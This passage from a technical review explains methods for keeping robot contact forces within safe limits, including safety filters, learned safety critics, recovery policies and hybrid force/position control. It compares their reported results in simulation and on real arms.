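where κ is a small constant, so the modelled force rises smoothly as the gap closes. With κ at 10⁻⁴ newton-metres, it is already 0.1 newtons at a gap of 1 millimetre. A filter can then predict the force one step ahead and choose the nearest command that keeps it below the limit. Since the prediction is a straight-line approximation, it is sometimes too low, so Lee and colleagues add a safety margin based on earlier simulated runs.

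| Simulated system | Peak force without a filter | With a standard filter | With the added margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on a box | 121% of the limit | 100.1% | 99.9% |
| Pushing an object on a plane | 133% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tipping a box over | 121% | 100.3% | 98.3% |
| Hopping robot | 108% | 100.9% | 94.0% |

The filter with the margin had no violations. In the pushing task, the standard filter broke the limit 26 per cent of the time, but by amounts too small to show in the table, so a violation rate alone is a poor measure of danger. Tipping and hopping succeeded with the margin but failed with the standard filter.

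The margin is valid only for conditions like those in the earlier runs, and the results are for the smoothed model. Lee and colleagues derive, but do not test, a further margin to cover unsmoothed contact. It equals the effective mass times the possible range of speeds after contact, divided by the length of a time step. For a 4-kilogram hand, a speed range of 0.1 metres per second and steps of 10 milliseconds, this margin is 40 newtons, which is more than the force limit in most of the tasks described so far.

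A third kind of filter limits kinetic energy. *ContactRL* (2025) applies one to a reinforcement-learning policy for work alongside people, aiming to keep contact force below 50 newtons without modelling the contact. By the earlier impact formula, however, the peak force for a given kinetic energy rises with stiffness. At 0.025 joules, it is 50 newtons for a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and 224 newtons for a stiffness of a million. A limit on kinetic energy also doesn't restrict the force of a slow, steady push.

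### Avoidance for the arm, contact for the hand

Designers can also set different rules for different parts of the robot, so that the hand may touch things while the rest of the arm avoids them. *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris, 2021) does this with Riemannian motion policies (RMPs). Each is a simple behaviour, such as moving towards a target or slowing down near an obstacle, with a priority that depends on the robot's state. The controller blends the behaviours according to their priorities.

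In their system, RMP-VICES, a learned policy chooses the hand's next displacement and stiffness. At points along the arm, other behaviours damp motion towards obstacles, with a priority proportional to

(approach speed)² / (distance)⁴.

Halving the distance multiplies the priority by 16, and a part that is moving away from the obstacle has no priority at all.

In simulation, adding the behaviours to the learned controller reduced collisions during training by 40 per cent for opening a door and 55 per cent for pushing a block. It also reduced joint-limit violations by more than 90 per cent in all three tasks. Shaw and colleagues then placed new obstacles in the trained robot's way and ran 100 trials per task.

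| Task | Collisions without avoidance | Collisions with RMP-VICES |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 56 | 25 |
| Opening a door | 61 | 5 |
| Pushing a block | 93 | 19 |

Collisions remained even though the controller had the exact position and shape of every obstacle. Blending makes avoidance a strong preference that a competing behaviour can still partly override. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no proof of safety and that the priorities took a lot of tuning.

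### Learning the model with caution

When nobody can supply an accurate model, a robot can learn one and stay cautious where it has little data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a policy that performs poorly but is safe, obtained for example from a simulator or from old data. While the robot explores, their algorithm SOOPER keeps a running total of cost, a number that measures unsafe behaviour. Before each action, it checks whether

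cost so far + predicted future cost + penalty for uncertainty < budget.

The predicted cost assumes that the robot will follow the safe policy after this one action. If the sum of the cost so far, the predicted cost and the uncertainty penalty reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over at once. Suppose that the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted cost is 3. The robot can try the action if the penalty is 2, because the sum is 9, but not if the penalty is 4, because the sum is 11.

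The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, and it limits only the expected cost of an episode, so a rare hard blow can still occur. It also requires a safe starting policy and a known upper bound on how fast the dynamics change. A rigid impact does not fit that assumption because it changes the hand's velocity almost instantly. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on simulated benchmarks and real hardware, and the results supported the theory.

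*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applies similar caution to touching unfamiliar objects, such as pantry items whose weight and stability the robot doesn't know. The robot learns a safety function q(x), which must stay below a threshold. It predicts q in places it has not tried using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The robot starts with a set of states known to be safe and adds a new state only if that state is safe and the robot can reach it and return without leaving safe states. The method allows for motions with random outcomes, such as a pushed object that slides unpredictably, but assumes that the probabilities of those outcomes are known.

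How far the robot can safely move depends on how fast q can change. Suppose q is contact force, the threshold is 5 newtons and the robot has measured 2. If the force can rise by at most 1,000 newtons per metre, the robot can safely move another 3 millimetres. If it can rise by 50,000 newtons per metre, the safe distance is only 0.06 millimetres. Shinde and colleagues demonstrated the approach in simulation and on a real arm. This guarantee is also probabilistic, so it limits the chance of a violation but does not rule one out.

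## Can the robot learn to avoid dangerous forces, or make its mistakes in simulation?

SOOPER and the Safe Stochastic Explorer require prior knowledge, such as a safe starting policy or a limit on how fast contact force can rise. A designer without such knowledge can have the robot learn from recorded accidents which commands tend to lead to accidents and avoid them, but this approach lacks the other methods' proof of safety.

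*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses three learned parts. A task policy chooses commands to complete the task. A *safety critic* estimates how likely a command is to lead to a violation, such as a force above the limit. A *recovery policy* takes over when that estimate is too high and acts only to lower it.

Let c be 1 if a command breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a violation ends the trial. The critic learns a score Q for each state s and command a that satisfies

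Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and command, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. An immediate violation scores 1, and one that is certain to follow n commands later scores γⁿ. If γ is 1, Q is simply the probability that the trial will end in a violation. The robot carries out the task policy's command if its score is at most a threshold ε, and the recovery policy's command otherwise.

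### Why a critic needs failures

If every recorded command was harmless, c is always 0, and scoring every command zero satisfies the equation exactly. A critic trained on such data would rate any command as safe.

Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recorded violations before the task policy starts exploring. They acknowledge that these violations have to be caused somehow, but a script or a supervised robot can do this in a controlled way, for example by steering towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling them, the robot did much worse when the critic wasn't trained beforehand. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for this training. On a real surgical research robot that had to avoid 3D-printed obstacles, the method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best one.

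For contact tasks, a designer could record the failures using cheap parts, or set the force limit well below the level that causes damage. A low limit would also make the critic reject some harmless pushes.

A correct warning does not always prevent the accident. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. They consider this encouraging because a robot could call a person when the recovery policy takes over, but a person would still be too slow to stop an impact.

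### Variable stiffness in a blind maze

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) added adjustable stiffness to this scheme. The task imitates laying cable in wall slots. Without a camera, a Franka arm moves a peg 3 centimetres wide through a winding channel 5 centimetres wide and 70 centimetres long. In simulation, three heavy balls block the way, so the robot has to push.

The policy chooses a displacement of up to 3 centimetres along x and y, and two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a move along one axis, the robot's steady push is at most 9 newtons at the softest setting and 30 newtons at the stiffest. The robot learned to be stiff in its direction of travel and soft sideways, and to stiffen when it met the balls.

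With the stiffness fixed at 300, the robot had the fewest violations but got stuck at the balls. SRL-VIC succeeded most often and had fewer violations than a robot with a fixed stiffness of 1,000 or one with variable stiffness but no critic. The trained policy completed 100 simulated runs without a violation, although violations had accumulated throughout training.

The critic received only forces and torques, so that it could not memorise where the walls were. This helped when the team rearranged the walls on a real table. In one new layout, the robot never found the exit but stayed within the force limit. But force readings in free space are the same whether a wall is a millimetre or a centimetre away, so before first contact the critic can estimate a command's risk only from its size and stiffness. It did rate larger and stiffer moves as riskier.

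The critic is also permissive because the team used a discount of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.7. A command that is certain to lead to a violation one command later scores 0.65, so even a perfect critic would allow it. A perfect critic would also allow a command with a 60 per cent chance of an immediate violation, if the command was otherwise harmless.

On the real arm, the policy succeeded in four of five trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. The team blamed inaccurate dynamics and force sensing in the simulator. After more training in simulation with noise added to the readings, the policy succeeded in all six trials.

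### A reflex during the movement

SRL-VIC checks each command once, before the movement begins. Zhang's thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (2026), presents a second system, Bresa, as an extension that also checks while the arm is moving. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (*Bresa*, 2025) modelled it on reflexes, which the spinal cord triggers without waiting for the brain. A slow task policy picks a displacement, and the controller divides it into small steps. The critic scores every step in the fast control loop. If the risk is too high, the software interrupts the movement and the recovery policy takes over.

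Because this critic mostly evaluates small moves, it learned poorly from data in which all sizes were equally common, so the team made small moves more frequent. The data for the maze contained 50,000 moves, of which 6,034 exceeded the force limit of 30 newtons.

The team compared Bresa with a version that checks only once per decision. The figures are averages over 12 training runs.

| Task | When the critic checks | Successes | Violations |
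|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2-D navigation, 120 episodes | once per decision | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Simple 2-D navigation, 120 episodes | at every small step | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| Contact maze, 500 episodes | once per decision | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Contact maze, 500 episodes | at every small step | 81.6 | 165.6 |

In the maze, the reflex cut violations by 39 per cent. Each violation, a force above 30 newtons, ended the episode, and a third of the training episodes still ended that way. On a real arm, that would mean about 166 excessive contacts, in addition to the 6,034 in the data for the critic.

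The trained policy was much safer. The best of the 12 exceeded the limit in 2 of 200 simulated runs. After further training in simulation, it completed all ten runs on a real arm without a violation, including runs in which someone pushed the arm with a stick. Ten clean runs are statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26 per cent. Zhang and colleagues note that they tested Bresa on only one contact task and that its performance depends heavily on its settings.

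### Letting the policy choose force or position control

In the task frame formalism, the programmer decides whether each direction is under force or position control. In Brown and colleagues' method, MATCH (Mode-Aware Training for Contact Handling), the policy makes this choice 15 times a second for each of the three directions of translation. Rotation stays under position control because the team considered torque sensors unreliable.

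For each translation, a neural network outputs a probability ρ of using force control, a bell curve of position targets and a bell curve of force targets. The software uses ρ to choose randomly between force and position control, then sends the arm only the target for the chosen mode.

This makes learning harder. The algorithm makes actions more probable when they lead to high rewards, and a straightforward version treats both targets as part of the action. If a position command slides the peg into the hole, this version also reinforces a force target that the arm never used. MATCH counts only the part that reached the arm. The probability of an action along one axis is

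ρ · p(force target) under force control, and

(1 − ρ) · p(position target) under position control,

where p is the probability density of the target. With this change, the robot learned about as fast as with position control alone, while the straightforward version took considerably longer.

Another difficulty is the danger of force control in free space, where the robot spends most of its time early in training. It learns that force control leads to failure and stops trying it, even in contact, where it would help. Brown and colleagues add a *selection loss*, a penalty during training for choosing the wrong mode:

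L = −Σᵢ [ψᵢ ln ρᵢ + (1 − ψᵢ) ln(1 − ρᵢ)].

Here ψᵢ is 1 if the peg is in contact along axis i and 0 if it isn't. In free space, the penalty is 2.3 for a ρ of 0.9 and 0.1 for a ρ of 0.1. In contact, the penalties are reversed. The simulator supplies the true value of ψ.

The trained policy used force control in 84 per cent of contact steps and 2.9 per cent of free-space steps. It approached the hole under position control, then switched the z axis to force control to hold the peg against the rim while it searched sideways. As the peg went in, the policy again used mostly position control on the z axis. Engineers program similar strategies by hand.

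The loss penalizes force control in free space but does not prevent it. At 15 steps per second, 2.9 per cent is on average one force-control step for every 2.3 seconds of free motion. Each step lasts 67 milliseconds, about half the time the 20-newton push in the earlier example took to accelerate a hand to 0.7 metres per second.

### How often the pegs broke

Brown and colleagues trained five policies per method in simulation and tested each in 100 trials, with the 10-newton break threshold.

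| Method | Success | Pegs broken | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | 95.4% | 1.6% | 1.9 N |
| Variable impedance | 95.2% | 1.4% | 2.0 N |
| Straightforward force/position choice | 98.2% | 0.4% | 3.0 N |
| MATCH | 97.0% | 0.0% | 2.7 N |
| MATCH without the selection loss | 82.0% | 8.2% | 1.7 N |

MATCH broke no pegs in 500 trials, while position control broke 8 and MATCH without the selection loss broke 41. Variable impedance control, in which the policy sets the controller's gains as well as the position target, broke 7. The difference between 0 and 7 or 8 is small, since break rates varied by one or two percentage points between training runs of the same method.

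Average force was a poor measure of damage. The version that broke the most pegs had the lowest average force, partly because it touched the workpiece less often. It also chose force control less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so runaway force commands can hardly explain its broken pegs. The selection loss seems to have helped mainly by keeping the robot practising force control until that skill became useful.

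When the team gave the policies increasingly wrong estimates of the hole's position, MATCH and variable impedance showed no significant difference in success or breakage. This supports letting the policy regulate force in some way, but it doesn't support choosing force control over adjustable stiffness.

These figures exclude exploration during training, which took 3 million steps per run, or about 56 hours of robot time at 15 steps a second. Each attempt lasted at most 150 steps, so each run included at least 20,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues do not report how many pegs broke during training, but a rate of 1 per cent would have meant at least 200 breaks per run, which in simulation does no physical damage.

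### From simulation to a real arm

The team then ran more than 1,600 insertions on a real Franka arm, with no further training. For each method, they tried five policies and tested the most successful one with increasing errors in the hole's position. With errors of up to 7.5 millimetres, for a hole 8 millimetres wide, MATCH succeeded in 68 per cent of trials and position control in 33 per cent. Variable impedance succeeded about as often as MATCH, but it had the highest peak forces, and MATCH's average force was up to about 30 per cent lower than variable impedance's.

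The only recorded break occurred under position control. This is weaker evidence than the simulated result because the real arm had a higher break threshold and its force readings were smoothed.

Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, give more detail on peak forces after transfer. They trained policies in simulation with a force threshold F_th as one of the inputs and a penalty of

β · max(0, |F| − F_th),

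where |F| is the size of the contact force and β is a constant. The threshold varied during training, so an operator could later choose a value without retraining. The team also varied friction, the mass of the parts and the controller's stiffness, a technique called *dynamics randomisation*, to prepare the policy for a real arm that differs from the simulated one.

On the real arm, they set the threshold to 7.5 newtons and had the robot insert an 8-millimetre peg. Each row of the table covers 45 trials. IndustReal is an earlier system trained in simulation.

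| Policy | Success | Average force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Same stiffness, no force penalty | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
| Softer controller, no force penalty | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
| IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |

The penalty clearly made the robot gentler, but the average peak was still 70 per cent above the threshold. Training had discouraged forces above 7.5 newtons, but nothing prevented the policy from using them. A softer controller reduced the peaks slightly more, but more insertions failed.

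Tests on a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 newtons to close gave similar evidence. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 newtons after each attempt it judged a failure. In nine of ten tests, the buckle closed on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 newtons. In the other test, it closed on the second attempt, when the threshold was 12.5 newtons, so the robot must have pushed at least 2.5 newtons beyond the threshold.

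### What the simulator can get wrong

Training in simulation keeps the most dangerous exploration away from real parts, gearboxes and bystanders. The result then depends on how well the simulator reproduces contact, and short impacts are especially hard to simulate. Brown and colleagues' simulator updated its physics 120 times a second, or every 8.3 milliseconds. In the earlier spring model, a 4-kilogram hand that hits a surface with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre bounces off after 6.3 milliseconds. The whole impact would fit between two updates, so the simulated peak force would depend heavily on how the software approximates contact.

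Randomising friction and stiffness helps only if the range includes the real values and the simulator represents the relevant effect. Noseworthy and colleagues note that excessive forces can still occur on a real robot after such training. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list transfer from simulation under safety constraints as one of the field's open problems.

None of these policies learned on the real arm. When SRL-VIC got stuck, the team went back to the simulator. If a real part differs too much from its model, the robot may have to continue learning on hardware, where exploration noise again acts on real objects. Even without further learning, Brown and colleagues had to cut the random spread of the commands to 5 per cent of its learned size before the policies for position control and the straightforward hybrid method performed well on the real arm.

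Some of the training aids would also be less reliable on a real robot. The selection loss depends on whether the peg is touching something, which a real robot would have to infer from noisy force readings. The robot could keep a critic trained in simulation, but the critic's warnings would reflect simulated failures until the robot had experienced real ones. Noseworthy and colleagues observe that groups who train assembly directly on real robots typically use controllers designed to prevent excessive forces.
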